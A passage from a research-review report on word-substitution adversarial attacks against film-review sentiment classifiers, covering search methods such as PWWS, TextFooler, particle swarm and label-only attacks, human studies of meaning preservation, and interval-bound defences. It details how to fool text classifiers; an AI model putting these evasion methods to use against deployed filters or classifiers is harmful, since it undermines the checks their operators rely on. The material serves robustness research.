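| C | 0.05 | 0.300 | 0.15 | 0.045 |

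The attack replaces B first, although the classifier depends most on A, because none of A's synonyms does much damage.

The exponential reduces the effect of saliency on the order of replacement. A is six times as salient as C, but its weight is only 1.28 times as large. PWWS therefore replaces C before A, whereas multiplying saliency directly by the drop would have put A (0.015) ahead of C (0.0075).

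On a BiLSTM with a clean accuracy of 84.86%, PWWS cut accuracy to 2.00% by replacing 3.38% of the words. Ren and colleagues also ran simpler attacks with the same synonyms. Random synonyms left accuracy at 37.79%, while going through the review in reading order and choosing the most damaging synonym for each word lowered it to 3.57%. Most of the gain over random synonyms therefore comes from the choice of synonym, and replacing words in a good order mainly reduces how many are replaced. That reduction was small on the BiLSTM, from 4.34% of the words to 3.38%, but large on a convolutional network, from 15.06% to 3.81%.

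One of their figures doesn't fit the rest. For a comparison with human readers, they took 100 reviews altered to mislead the same BiLSTM, and it labelled 12% of them correctly. If the true rate were 2%, a random sample of 100 would contain 12 or more correctly labelled reviews about once in a million draws. They probably selected the two sets of reviews differently.

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which also ranks the words but chooses each replacement only when it reaches that word. Like Samanta and Mehta, it defines a word's importance as the drop in the correct label's probability when the word is deleted, but it measures the drop by running the classifier on each shortened text instead of estimating it from gradients. If deleting a word changes the label, the score also includes the rise in the new label's probability. With only two labels,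 this rise equals the drop in the correct label's probability, so the score doubles. The doubling can't change the ranking, because a deletion that pushes the correct label below 50% already causes a larger drop than any deletion that doesn't.

After discarding very common words such as "the", the attack takes the most important word and proceeds as follows:

1. It collects up to 50 neighbours in the counter-fitted space with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and keeps those with the same part of speech.
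2. It inserts each one and rejects it if a sentence encoder, a network that turns a passage into a single vector, finds the new text too unlike the old.
3. If any remaining candidate changes the label, it takes the one that keeps the text most similar to the original, and stops.
4. Otherwise it inserts the candidate that lowers the classifier's confidence the most, provided that one does lower it, and moves on to the next word.

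The condition in the last step fixes a weakness of the simple search by Alzantot and colleagues, which kept replacements that helped the classifier. Jin and colleagues attacked a BiLSTM with 200-dimensional GloVe vectors on 1,000 reviews, and its accuracy fell from 89.8% to 0.3%. TextFooler changed 5.1% of the words, or about 11 in an average review of 215 words. It submitted 666 texts per review to the classifier, roughly 215 of them for the ranking.

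The order in which an attack changes words matters more when it can change only a few. In a test on the transformer BERT, replacing the ranking with a random order while holding the share of changed words fixed raised accuracy under attack from 11.5% to 68.3% on single-sentence film reviews. The reading-order attack of Ren and colleagues, by contrast, could continue until the label changed, and long reviews gave it many words to try.

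Neither ranking gives the best possible search. *Searching for a Search Method* (2020) compared several searches in 15 combinations of models and datasets. Plain greedy search, which tests every possible replacement again after each change, beat PWWS by 2.5% on average, and PWWS needed more queries in 8 of the 15 cases. The genetic algorithm did even worse. It usually needed more queries than a beam search that kept the eight best versions at each step, and it had a higher success rate than the beam search in only one case.

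### Moving a swarm, or taking a random walk

*Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) changed both the substitution sets and the search. Its sets come from HowNet, a knowledge base that describes more than 100,000 English and Chinese words with about 2,000 basic units of meaning. One word may replace another if they have the same part of speech and some sense of one has exactly the same units as some sense of the other. On IMDb this gives an average of 13.92 substitutes per word, compared with 3.55 from WordNet and 3.44 from the filtered neighbours of the genetic attack. The rule is loose enough that HowNet gives about 60 substitutes for "pie", including "cake", "cheese" and "popcorn", while WordNet gives none.

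The search is a particle swarm, an optimisation method that imitates the movement of flocks:

1. Make 60 copies of the review and replace one random word in each.
2. For each copy, remember the best version it has had so far, measured by the probability of the wrong label. Remember the best version in the whole swarm as well. Stop if any copy has the wrong label.
3. Let each copy move towards its own best version, and then towards the swarm's best, by taking over some of their words.
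4. Change a further random word in some copies. The chance of this falls as a copy moves away from the original, and reaches zero when half of its words differ.

The process repeats for at most 20 rounds. Over the run, a copy's probability of moving towards its own best version falls from 0.8 to 0.2, while its probability of moving towards the swarm's best rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The copies therefore explore separately at first and gather around the best version later.

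A "velocity" $v_d$ for each word $d$ determines whether a moving copy takes over that word, with probability $\sigma(v_d)$. The published update is

$$v_d \leftarrow \omega v_d + (1-\omega)\bigl[I(p_d, x_d) + I(g_d, x_d)\bigr],$$

where $x_d$ is the copy's present word, $p_d$ and $g_d$ are the words in its own best version and the swarm's best, and $I$ equals 1 for identical words and −1 for different ones. The weight $\omega$ falls from 0.8 to 0.2. The signs look like a misprint. Where a copy differs from both best versions, repeated updates push $v_d$ towards −2, so the chance of adopting the better word sinks towards 12%. With the signs reversed it would rise towards 88%, as one would expect of a swarm that gathers around its best member.

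The attack succeeded on all 1,000 reviews against a BiLSTM with 300-dimensional GloVe vectors and a clean accuracy of 89.10%, changing 3.71% of the words on average. Zang and colleagues used only reviews of 10 to 100 words that the network had classified correctly before the attack.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages*, replaced the population of texts with a single text on a random walk. They use Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a standard way to draw from a probability distribution that is hard to sample directly. Here the distribution favours texts that are both fluent and misclassified:

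$$\pi(x) \propto \mathrm{LM}(x)\cdot C(\tilde y \mid x).$$

$\mathrm{LM}(x)$ is the text's probability under a language model, and $C(\tilde y \mid x)$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to the wrong label $\tilde y$. The attack goes through the review word by word. At each position, one language model that reads forwards and another that reads backwards select 30 words that fit the context. The attack then proposes a replacement, insertion or deletion, which turns $x$ into $x'$, and accepts it with probability

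$$\alpha = \min\left\{1,\ \frac{\pi(x')\,g(x \mid x')}{\pi(x)\,g(x' \mid x)}\right\}.$$

The factor $g(x' \mid x)$ is the probability of proposing $x'$ from $x$. If proposals in both directions are equally likely, the walk always accepts a text with a higher value of $\pi$, and accepts one with half the current value half the time. It can therefore leave a local maximum that would trap a search accepting only improvements. It stops when the label changes, or after 200 proposals.

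The white-box version uses gradients to choose the 30 candidates and only replaces words. It succeeded on 99.9% of 1,000 reviews that the BiLSTM initially classified correctly, using an average of 748 queries. The black-box version succeeded on 98.7% with 1,372 queries, and the genetic attack had the same success rate on the same model with 1,428, so gradients account for nearly all of the reduction in queries. This attack is less constrained than the others because its replacements don't have to be close in meaning to the original words.

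### When the attacker sees only the label

All of these attacks use the classifier's confidence scores, which its owner can easily hide. *TextDecepter* (2020) therefore assumed an attacker who receives only the label, as did *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) a few months later.

Without scores, the attacker can't tell whether a swap has helped unless the label changes. Maheshwary and colleagues get around this by starting from the wrong side of the boundary and working back:

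1. They replace randomly chosen words with random synonyms, drawn from the 50 nearest counter-fitted neighbours with the same part of speech, until the label changes. At most 30% of the words may change.
2. They restore original words one at a time, beginning with those that bring the text closest to the original, for as long as the label stays wrong.
3. They run a genetic search on the words that are still altered. It keeps only misclassified versions and favours those most similar to the original, so the fitness no longer depends on the classifier's confidence.

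This attack reduced a GloVe BiLSTM from 89.8% to 0.2% accuracy and changed 2.9% of the words, compared with TextFooler's 5.1%. It needs fewer changes, even though the attacker has less information, because TextFooler stops as soon as the label changes and never undoes replacements that later ones have made unnecessary. Two of this attack's three steps consist almost entirely of undoing such replacements. In a test on BERT, the share of altered words was 20.1% after the first step, 6.0% after the second and 3.1% after the third.

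The attack succeeded on 99.8% of the reviews that were initially classified correctly, and only its first step can produce the wrong label. Replacing at most 30% of the words with random synonyms was therefore enough to change the label of nearly all of them, perhaps after several attempts. The attack probably needs many queries. Maheshwary and colleagues don't report a count with their results, but their limits allow more than 10,000 per review.

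An attacker who can't query the target has to alter the review to fool another model and hope that it also fools the target. *Q-FAKER* (2025) studies this setting, in which the attacker also lacks the target's training data and gets a single attempt. Reviews altered by ordinary attacks transfer poorly. Jin and colleagues found that their LSTM still correctly labelled 84.9% of the reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool a convolutional network, and 85.1% of those altered to fool BERT. The LSTM would have misclassified some of the rest even without alteration.

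### How far accuracy falls

The table gives results for undefended LSTMs. "Correct" is accuracy under attack over all tested reviews, and "flipped" is the attack success rate over reviews the model classified correctly before the attack. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Attack | Source | Clean accuracy | Result | Words changed | Queries per review | Reviews tested | Length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
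| Genetic | Alzantot and colleagues | 90% | 97% flipped | 14.7% | – | 1,000 | cut to 100 |
| Genetic | Jia and colleagues | – | 6.9% correct | – | – | 1,000 | – |
| Genetic | Zang and colleagues | 89.10% | 86.9% flipped | 9.76% | – | 1,000 | 10–100 |
| Genetic | Zhang and colleagues | 83.1% | 98.7% flipped | – | 1,428 | 1,000 | – |
| Genetic | Bouri and Saoud | 89.1% | 1.6% correct | – | – | 1,000 | – |
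| PWWS | Ren and colleagues | 84.86% | 2.00% correct | 3.38% | – | 2,000 | average 326 |
| PWWS | Bouri and Saoud | 89.1% | 0.2% correct | – | – | 1,000 | – |
| TextFooler | Jin and colleagues | 89.8% | 0.3% correct | 5.1% | 666 | 1,000 | average 215 |
| Particle swarm | Zang and colleagues | 89.10% | 100% flipped | 3.71% | – | 1,000 | 10–100 |
| Particle swarm | Bouri and Saoud | 89.1% | 0.3% correct | – | – | 1,000 | – |
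| Metropolis–Hastings, black-box | Zhang and colleagues | 83.1% | 98.7% flipped | – | 1,372 | 1,000 | – |
| Metropolis–Hastings, white-box | Zhang and colleagues | 83.1% | 99.9% flipped | – | 748 | 1,000 | – |
| Label only | Maheshwary and colleagues | 89.8% | 0.2% correct | 2.9% | – | 1,000 | average 215 |

The most recent rows come from *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025), which compares defences and includes an undefended GloVe BiLSTM as a baseline. Neither Ren and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues mention GloVe when describing their networks.

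Some attacks are much less effective. The attack in the student project by Anderson, Bartolo and Tandon left its LSTM at 39.86% accuracy. A genetic search that Mathai and colleagues published in 2020 flipped an average of only 36.45% of IMDb labels across three LSTM variants, and the average doesn't show whether all three held up equally well. These results are weak evidence of the classifiers' robustness, because better searches reduce the same kind of network's accuracy almost to zero.

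The genetic attack's success rate ranges from 86.9% to 98.7%. Measured on all reviews, the lower rate would correspond to about 11.7% accuracy, compared with the 1.6% that Bouri and Saoud report for a network with the same clean accuracy. Part of the difference comes from how many substitute words are available. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2020) found that the genetic attack's language-model filter removes an average of 65% of the candidate words, and PWWS has no such filter. Zang and colleagues raised the genetic attack's success rate from 86.9% to 96.9% just by loosening its limits on distance and fluency, though this also changed the meaning of texts more often.

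Zang and colleagues also combined different substitution sets with different searches, which helps to separate the two influences:

| Substitutes | Search | BiLSTM, flipped | BERT, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered neighbours | greedy | 80.9% | 62.5% |
| WordNet | greedy | 87.2% | 73.0% |
| HowNet | greedy | 95.2% | 80.5% |
| Filtered neighbours | genetic | 86.9% | 87.5% |
| WordNet | genetic | 95.5% | 92.9% |
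| WordNet | particle swarm | 98.7% | 96.2% |
| HowNet | particle swarm | 100% | 98.7% |

This comparison omits two combinations, filtered neighbours with particle swarm search and HowNet substitutes with genetic search, because the paper prints identical figures for both in every column, probably by mistake. On the BiLSTM, changing the substitution set while keeping greedy search changes the success rate by 14.3 points, and changing the search method while keeping WordNet substitutes changes it by 11.5 points. Both effects are too large to ignore, so a higher success rate is weak evidence that one search method is better than another if the attacks also used different substitution sets.

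Even attacks with the same name can differ. The version of PWWS in TextAttack, a software library of published attacks, does not replace names, because this step needs the whole dataset and its correct labels in advance. Comparisons can also mix results from different classifiers. Jin and colleagues and Maheshwary and colleagues both compare their own results with the genetic attack's original figures, which Alzantot and colleagues measured on their own LSTM.

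### Why the classifiers fail

Many small shifts add up. For a white-box view of this, let $s$ be the log-odds of the correct label, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and let $J_i$ be the derivative of $s$ with respect to the vector of word $i$. If the changes are small, replacing the words $x_i$ with $\tilde x_i$ shifts the score by about

$$\Delta s \approx \sum_i J_i \cdot \bigl(v(\tilde x_i) - v(x_i)\bigr),$$

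where $v$ gives a word's vector. A classifier that is 95% confident has log-odds of about 2.9. TextFooler changed about 11 words per review, so a shift of 0.27 from each would be enough. Random synonyms would produce shifts in both directions, and eleven of that size would typically add up to only about 0.9. The attacker chooses the synonyms whose shifts all point the same way.

Ren and colleagues' results are consistent with this. On their BiLSTM, random replacement changed 17.77% of the words and still failed much more often than PWWS, which changed 3.38%. In a review of average length, these are about 58 and 11 words.

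*A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) compares film reviews with shorter news texts and suggests that length helps the attacker. Longer reviews still need more word changes, though these make up a smaller share of the text. Against LSTMs, TextFooler replaced 14.9% of the words in single-sentence film reviews, or about three words in an average of 20. In the longer IMDb reviews, it replaced about 11 words. It would have needed about 32, the same 14.9%, if a word's influence shrank in exact proportion to the review's length, as averaging the hidden states might suggest. The attack probably needed far fewer because a long review gives it more words from which to pick the most sensitive ones.

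Replacing a single word can also have a large effect. In one review from Ren and colleagues, changing "funny" to "laughable" took their BiLSTM from 96.72% confidence in the positive label to 74.78% in the negative one, a shift of about 4.5 in log-odds. The review goes on to call the film one of its studio's best and recommends it highly, so a reader would take "laughable" as a compliment. Fixed word vectors contribute to the error because they give the network the same input for "laughable" in every review. The LSTM could in principle use the context to correct for this, but ordinary training doesn't require it to give the same answer for synonyms. It learns how to respond to each word from the training reviews that contain it, and "laughable" may have appeared mostly in complaints.

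The training reviews also link labels to words that express no opinion, such as the names that Anderson and colleagues found among the strongest signals. An attack by Zhang and colleagues provides indirect evidence that such links are common. It could not alter a review's existing opinion words, like "great", or negations, like "not", but it still flipped 98.7% of the labels. A classifier that relied mainly on the reviewer's stated opinions should have resisted better. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the attack might have inserted new opinion words elsewhere in the review.

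Most reviews altered to fool one network don't fool another trained on the same data. This suggests that many of the weaknesses are specific to the individual network, rather than the result of accidental connections in the training data. This is also weak evidence, because most attacks stop as soon as the label changes. The altered review then lies just past one network's decision boundary, so a network with a slightly different boundary can still classify it correctly.

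### Convolutional networks, BERT and large language models

The failure isn't specific to LSTMs. The following figures show accuracy on IMDb before and after the same attack on different kinds of network:

| Attack | Source | Convolutional network | BiLSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | Ren and colleagues | 86.55% → 5.50% | 84.86% → 2.00% | – |
| PWWS | Bouri and Saoud | 89.7% → 0.6% | 89.1% → 0.2% | – |
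| Genetic | Bouri and Saoud | 89.7% → 2.6% | 89.1% → 1.6% | – |
| Particle swarm | Bouri and Saoud | 89.7% → 1.4% | 89.1% → 0.3% | – |
| TextFooler | Jin and colleagues | 89.2% → 0.0% | 89.8% → 0.3% | 90.9% → 13.6% |
| Label only | Maheshwary and colleagues | 89.2% → 0.0% | 89.8% → 0.2% | 90.0% → 1.1% |

Convolutional networks and BiLSTMs are about equally vulnerable. The BiLSTM does slightly worse in the first four rows and slightly better in the last two, but these differences are small compared with those between papers. Reading the whole review through a gated memory evidently gives no more protection than reading it through a short sliding window.

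BERT appears more robust than the BiLSTM under TextFooler, which had to change 6.1% of the words and use 1,134 queries, compared with 5.1% and 666 for the BiLSTM. Bouri and Saoud report a similar result for BERT, a fall from 92.1% to 10.3%. The label-only attack, however, leaves BERT with 1.1% accuracy and changes only 3.13% of the words. This contradicts the idea that fixed vectors are the main problem, which BERT's resistance to TextFooler might seem to support because BERT represents a word differently in each context.

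BERT's advantage depends heavily on the attacker's search method. In the experiments of Zang and colleagues, greedy attacks flipped 14 to 18 percentage points fewer labels on BERT than on the BiLSTM. With a genetic or particle swarm search, the difference was never more than three points, and in one case BERT did slightly worse. Most reviews can still be altered to change BERT's label, but a greedy search chooses one replacement at a time and may miss combinations that work only together. Such combinations could well be more common with BERT because it processes each word in relation to the others.

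Bouri and Saoud cite earlier work reporting that large language models can also misclassify altered texts, but they tested no language model larger than BERT themselves. Testing a larger model would require more than a greedy attack, because BERT's accuracy under the greedy attack TextFooler was more than ten times its accuracy under the label-only attack.

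## Whether the altered reviews keep their meaning

An attack that brings accuracy close to zero shows a fault in the classifier only if the altered reviews still deserve their original labels. Several groups have therefore asked people to read the altered reviews. Readers usually give an altered review its original label, but they are much less likely to agree that it still means the same thing.

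### Readers mostly keep the label

In a study by Alzantot and colleagues, volunteers who read altered reviews gave the original label in 92.3% of their answers. The paper gives no such figure for unaltered reviews, so some of the 7.7% of mismatched answers may be ordinary misreadings. The volunteers also rated 100 pairs of original and altered reviews from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The average was 2.23, which the researchers call a small difference, though it is only slightly on the similar side of the scale's midpoint, 2.5.

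Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, had people carry out the attack as well as judge it. They gave each of 43 crowdworkers four IMDb reviews and asked them to mislead a RoBERTa classifier with 93.8% test accuracy. The workers could only replace individual words and were told to preserve meaning and grammar. After each attempt, they saw how the classifier's confidence had changed. Four algorithms attacked the same 170 reviews, including BAE, which takes its replacements from BERT's predictions for a hidden word.

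A separate group of crowdworkers then rated the sentiment of each text from 1 to 5, and each text received three or four ratings. Mozes and colleagues counted the sentiment as preserved if the average fell on the same side of 3 as the original label. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it and estimates how often an attack misled the classifier without misleading readers.

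| Attacker | Misclassified after the attack | Of these, sentiment preserved | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28% |
| Genetic | 38.2% | 86% | 33% |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% |
| Particle swarm | 100% | 82% | 82% |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% |

The human attackers did worst at preserving sentiment, perhaps because the interface highlighted the words that mattered most to the classifier, many of which were probably opinion words. But their successful, sentiment-preserving attacks took an average of only 10.9 attempts, compared with 515 queries for TextFooler and about 141,000 for the particle swarm. The human figure excludes the queries used to produce the highlighting.

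Failed attacks preserved sentiment more often than successful ones, at 98% against 86% for the genetic attack and 90% against 58% for people. Some successful attacks therefore changed the review's actual sentiment, and the classifier was right to change its prediction. The percentages may also slightly overstate how often the attacks preserved sentiment, because Mozes and colleagues dropped 80 texts with an average rating of exactly 3. A review whose sentiment became too unclear to classify would be left out instead of counting against the attack.

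Even so, a correction of this size would leave the LSTM's accuracy under attack very low. If 7% of the altered reviews that fooled Jin and colleagues' GloVe BiLSTM had really changed sentiment, as the RoBERTa figures suggest, its corrected accuracy under TextFooler would be about 7% instead of 0.3%. The true correction may be smaller, since TextFooler changed about 5% of the words to mislead the BiLSTM and about 8% to mislead RoBERTa.

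Readers may give an altered review its original label even when the replacements are not synonyms. One review called a film "one of the dullest movies" its writer had ever seen. TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest", the particle swarm attack changed it to "deepest", and RoBERTa labelled both versions positive. Readers gave both the lowest possible sentiment rating, 1.0, presumably because the rest of the review was clearly negative. RoBERTa had the same context, so its label was a mistake, but the mistake was giving one misleading word too much weight, not failing to recognise a synonym.

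*Elephant in the Room* (2020) evaluated the attacks using both automatic measures and human judgements. It found that most of them mislead the classifier, but they often produce unnatural language and don't properly preserve the original label.

### Fewer readers agree that the meaning survived

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, object to asking people how similar two texts are. Texts that share nearly all their words look similar even if they mean different things, so the question favours the attacker. They instead showed crowdworkers the original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and asked whether the changes preserved the original meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They sampled 100 successful adversarial examples for each combination of attack and dataset,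 collected ten answers per example, and set an average of 4 ("agree") as the standard an attack should meet.

Neither attack met it. The genetic attack on an LSTM averaged 2.70, below the neutral point. TextFooler's attacks on BERT averaged 3.28 over three datasets and 3.41 on IMDb. The raters often disagreed. On a typical pair, only about five of the ten chose the most common answer. Highlighting the changes may also have lowered the scores by drawing attention to words an ordinary reader would pass over.

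The altered texts also contain more grammatical errors. According to an automatic grammar checker, 52.8% of TextFooler's IMDb reviews and 32% of the genetic attack's texts had more errors than the originals. Mozes and colleagues used the same checker on their RoBERTa attacks and found similar shares, 56.5% and 37.1%. Many of the errors are ones people rarely make. Across 3,115 altered texts, "a" or "an" stood before a plural 294 times, compared with 20 times in the originals. Readers do not always notice such errors. When Morris and colleagues mixed real and altered single-sentence reviews, raters took 43% of the altered ones for real.

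They then built a stricter version of TextFooler. To set its limits, they asked raters which word pairs were interchangeable in general and which altered passages kept their meaning. The answers led them to require a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between a word and its replacement in the counter-fitted space. They give TextFooler's own limit as 0.5, although Jin and colleagues describe it as 0.7. They also required a similarity of 0.98 between encodings of the old and new text, and rejected any replacement that introduced a grammatical error. The average rating for meaning on IMDb rose to 4.06, and the attack mostly stopped working:

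| Limits on the attack | Success rate against BERT on IMDb |
|---|---|
| TextFooler's own | 85.0% |
| All strict limits | 13.9% |
| Strict, without the grammar check | 15.0% |
| Strict, without the limit on whole passages | 45.0% |
| Strict, without the limit on word pairs | 87.1% |

The limit on word pairs accounts for most of the drop in the attack's success rate. Without it, the attack succeeds as often as the original TextFooler, even with the other two checks in place. High success rates evidently depend on replacing words with related words that most people would not call synonyms.

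Some of the other 86% of reviews may still be vulnerable to an attack that preserves meaning. Raters judged the word pairs without seeing a review, so the limit also excludes replacements that preserve meaning only in a particular context. TextFooler's greedy search may also have missed combinations that the limits allowed. On single-sentence reviews, the genetic search did only slightly better under the strict limits (12.0% against 10.6%) despite using over a hundred times as many queries, but a long review offers many more combinations. Most importantly for this report, Morris and colleagues ran the strict attack only against BERT, which is harder to mislead with a greedy search than an LSTM is, so the attack's success rate against an LSTM could be well above 13.9%.

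The two human studies are compatible, because a review can change in meaning and still keep its label. "The acting was horrific" and "the acting was terrible" differ in meaning, but both are negative. The label is the right standard for deciding whether the classifier made an error, and by that standard most of the accuracy loss is real. The lower ratings for meaning matter more for defences, because training a classifier to treat the substitution sets as synonyms teaches it that some words are equivalent when they aren't.

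### What the substitution sets contain

Jia and colleagues print ten randomly chosen reviews that the genetic search altered to mislead a normally trained convolutional network. The choice of network matters little for judging whether the reviews keep their meaning, because they built the substitution sets the same way for their LSTM.

Some replacements keep the meaning, such as "greatest letdown" for "biggest letdown" or "themes" for "topics". Others match the wrong sense of the original word. A film "shot on a small budget" becomes one "murdered on a tiny budget", the curse of a play becomes the curse of a toy, and a reviewer who would recommend another film "over this one" now recommends it "finished this one". These errors make the text absurd but seldom affect its sentiment.

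The replacements for opinion words are more troubling. "Worst" becomes "toughest" in three of the ten reviews, including one that now describes "the toughest excuse for a motion picture". In a positive review, "incredible" becomes "unthinkable" and "beautiful" becomes "handsome". Elsewhere "bad" becomes "wicked", which can be praise in slang, and "stink" becomes "scent". The words in each pair are related. The worst part of an illness may well be the toughest, for example, and "incredible" once meant much the same as "unthinkable". In a film review, however, changing "worst" to "toughest" replaces a clear condemnation with a word that hardly expresses an opinion.

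A reader would probably still identify the sentiment of most of these reviews correctly, because the surrounding text makes it clear, as with "neatest". The reviewer who complains of the "toughest excuse" ends by telling people not to see the film, and the one who finds something "unthinkable" has just called the film a favourite.

The language-model filter lets such replacements through because it is lenient. Jia and colleagues compare the probability of the passage, up to six words on either side, before and after the swap, and accept the candidate if

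$$\log P(\text{altered passage}) \ge \log P(\text{original passage}) - 5 .$$

The altered passage may therefore be up to $e^5 \approx 148$ times less probable than the original. The filter also measures only how plausible the wording is, so a plausible phrase such as "the toughest writing and directing" can pass even if it changes the meaning.

### How small steps lead from "good" to "bad"

If neighbours were true synonyms, a defender could group them into classes and give each class a single vector, so that no swap would change the classifier's input. Jia and colleagues tried putting two words in the same class whenever a chain of neighbours connects them. Of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary, 19,122 ended up in one class, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Another 24,389 words had no neighbours, so the largest class holds about three quarters of the words that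 do. A classifier that used these classes would lose much of the information it needs. Later defences that merge words have to break these chains.

A chain of substitutions can span the distance between antonyms in the counter-fitted space, even though each step connects fairly close words. Morris and colleagues put the genetic attack's minimum cosine similarity at 0.75, which allows up to about 41 degrees per step. Counter-fitting aims to place antonyms 90 degrees apart, so three steps can cover that distance.

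An attacker in the setting of Jia and colleagues can take only one step from each original word, so chains of swaps don't let them turn "good" into "bad". But the chains still limit what any classifier can achieve. A positive review $x^{(0)}$ may be connected to a negative one $x^{(k)}$ by texts $x^{(1)}, x^{(2)}, \dots$ that each differ from the one before by a single allowed swap. A classifier that labels both ends correctly must change its label between some $x^{(j)}$ and $x^{(j+1)}$, so it is not robust on at least one of those two texts. It can still be robust on nearly all real reviews if the changes happen at texts that nobody would write. Robustness on every possible text, however, would require giving both ends the same label.

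### Small edits that do reverse the sentiment

A classifier that always output "positive" would resist every substitution attack on a positive review. Understanding a review also requires changing the label when a small edit changes the sentiment, which an attack experiment does not test.

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019), crowdworkers rewrote IMDb reviews so that the opposite label applied. They had to keep the text coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. Their edits included replacing "worst" with "wildest" in "one of the worst ever scenes", changing 3 stars to 8, putting scare quotes around praise, and inserting "supposed to be" before "fantastic". Kaushik and colleagues checked the results by hand, rejected about 2%, and kept one revision for each original, which gave 1,707 pairs for training, 245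 for validation and 488 for testing.

They then tested a small BiLSTM on the originals and the revisions:

| Training reviews | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on revisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| 3,400 originals | 80.4% | 59.6% |
| 19,000 originals | 86.3% | 68.0% |
| 1,700 revisions | 62.5% | 89.1% |
| 1,700 originals and their revisions | 81.5% | 92.0% |
| 19,000 originals and 1,700 revisions | 88.7% | 79.5% |

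After training on 1,700 original reviews, the BiLSTM did little better than chance on revised ones. The same network reached 89.1% on revisions after training on other revisions, so they aren't intrinsically hard. The network trained on originals had evidently relied on words that the editors left unchanged. When Kaushik and colleagues removed the edited passages from the training reviews, the BiLSTM still labelled 60.2% of the original test reviews correctly, although the remaining training text was compatible with either label. In simpler linear classifiers, "romantic" counted as evidence for a positive review and "horror" for a negative one.

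This BiLSTM learned its 50-dimensional word vectors from scratch, so the figures don't directly describe a GloVe classifier. Better vectors alone may not prevent the drop in accuracy. An LSTM trained on 19,000 reviews using ELMo, a pretrained network that gives each word a vector based on its context, fell from 86.5% to 64.3%. BERT fell only from 93.2% to 88.3%.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, turned the idea into a general method of testing. A contrast set is a group of texts close to one test example, written by experts and usually with a different correct label. The experts work without consulting a model, so that the set doesn't reflect one model's quirks. In their IMDb example, the edits change a director's effort from adding up "to so very little" to coming "to fruition", and the gags from "copious" to "hilarious".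 Gardner and colleagues call such sets almost the methodological opposite of adversarial examples, which change the model's answer but not the correct one. Across ten datasets, the models they tested did worse on contrast sets than on the original tests, by up to 25%.

Their measure, contrast consistency, counts a set as passed only if the model labels every text in it correctly. If each original review and its revision form a set, the BiLSTM trained on 1,700 originals passed at most 55.7% of the sets, its accuracy on revisions. Since its accuracy on originals was 79.3%, it passed at least $79.3 + 55.7 - 100 = 35.0\%$. A low score shows that something is wrong, but a high score would not prove that a model understands reviews, since no set covers every relevant edit.

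### Why resistance to substitutions could make this worse

Training against word substitutions teaches a classifier to ignore some changes that alter a review's meaning. If "toughest" may replace "worst" and "unthinkable" may replace "incredible", the classifier can keep its label fixed only by giving these words less weight. It then has less evidence to use when an editor reverses a review's sentiment by changing such words.

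Training against the attack could create a further problem, because it rewards a classifier for relying on words without neighbours, which the attacker can't replace. Some of these words, such as names, may carry no opinion but happen to appear mostly with one label. If a person revised a review to reverse its sentiment, those words would stay the same, and a classifier relying on them would wrongly keep the old label.

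Word vectors add a difficulty of their own. Suppose a defence limits how strongly the score $s$ for the correct label can respond to any movement of the vectors:

$$|s(x) - s(x')| \le K\, d(x, x'),$$

where $d$ adds up the distances between the word vectors at each position. Let $R$ be the largest distance that the allowed substitutions can cover together. This bound guarantees the label of $x$, with $s(x) > 0$, only if $KR < s(x)$. Now let an editor reverse the sentiment by moving the vectors a distance $D$. The label can change only if $KD \ge s(x)$, so $D$ must be greater than $R$. An edit of two or three words will rarely move the vectors further than swaps at fifty positions, particularly if it swaps antonyms that lie close together in GloVe. A classifier can escape this conflict only if it responds weakly to changes between synonyms and strongly to changes between opposites, even when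 the distances are equal.

Training could in principle produce such a classifier, and it might even help with revised reviews if it weakened accidental associations. The experiments described here don't settle the question, because Kaushik and colleagues tested no classifier trained against substitutions, and Jia and colleagues tested theirs only on unaltered reviews and on substitutions meant to preserve the label. A direct test would run a normally trained BiLSTM and a substitution-resistant one on the 488 pairs of original and revised reviews. It would need to compare how often each classifies both reviews in a pair correctly, because robust training also lowers accuracy on ordinary reviews, which could by itself explain a drop on the revised ones.

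## Guaranteed robustness by interval bounds, from 2019

When an attack fails, a better search might still succeed. Interval bound propagation (IBP) can rule this out for some reviews by computing bounds on the classifier's score that hold for every permitted combination of word substitutions. The method comes from research on image classifiers, where each pixel may vary within a small range. In 2019, Jia and colleagues extended it to sets of words and to the multiplications inside an LSTM, and trained networks to make the bounds tight. By their account, these were the first models provably robust to every combination of substitutions from such sets.

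### From a list of words to a range of scores

The calculation starts from the substitution set $S(x,i)$ at each position $i$. If $\phi(w)_j$ is coordinate $j$ of the vector for word $w$, the lowest and highest values of that coordinate over the set are

$$\ell_{ij} = \min_{w \in S(x,i)} \phi(w)_j, \qquad u_{ij} = \max_{w \in S(x,i)} \phi(w)_j .$$

These ranges describe the smallest box, with sides parallel to the axes, that contains the vectors of all the permitted words. The rest of the calculation uses this box instead of the individual words. The amount of computation depends on the length of the review but not on the number of variants, so the method can handle $10^{31}$ of them.

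The network computes every later value from earlier ones, so limits on the earlier values give limits on the later ones. An LSTM needs three rules:

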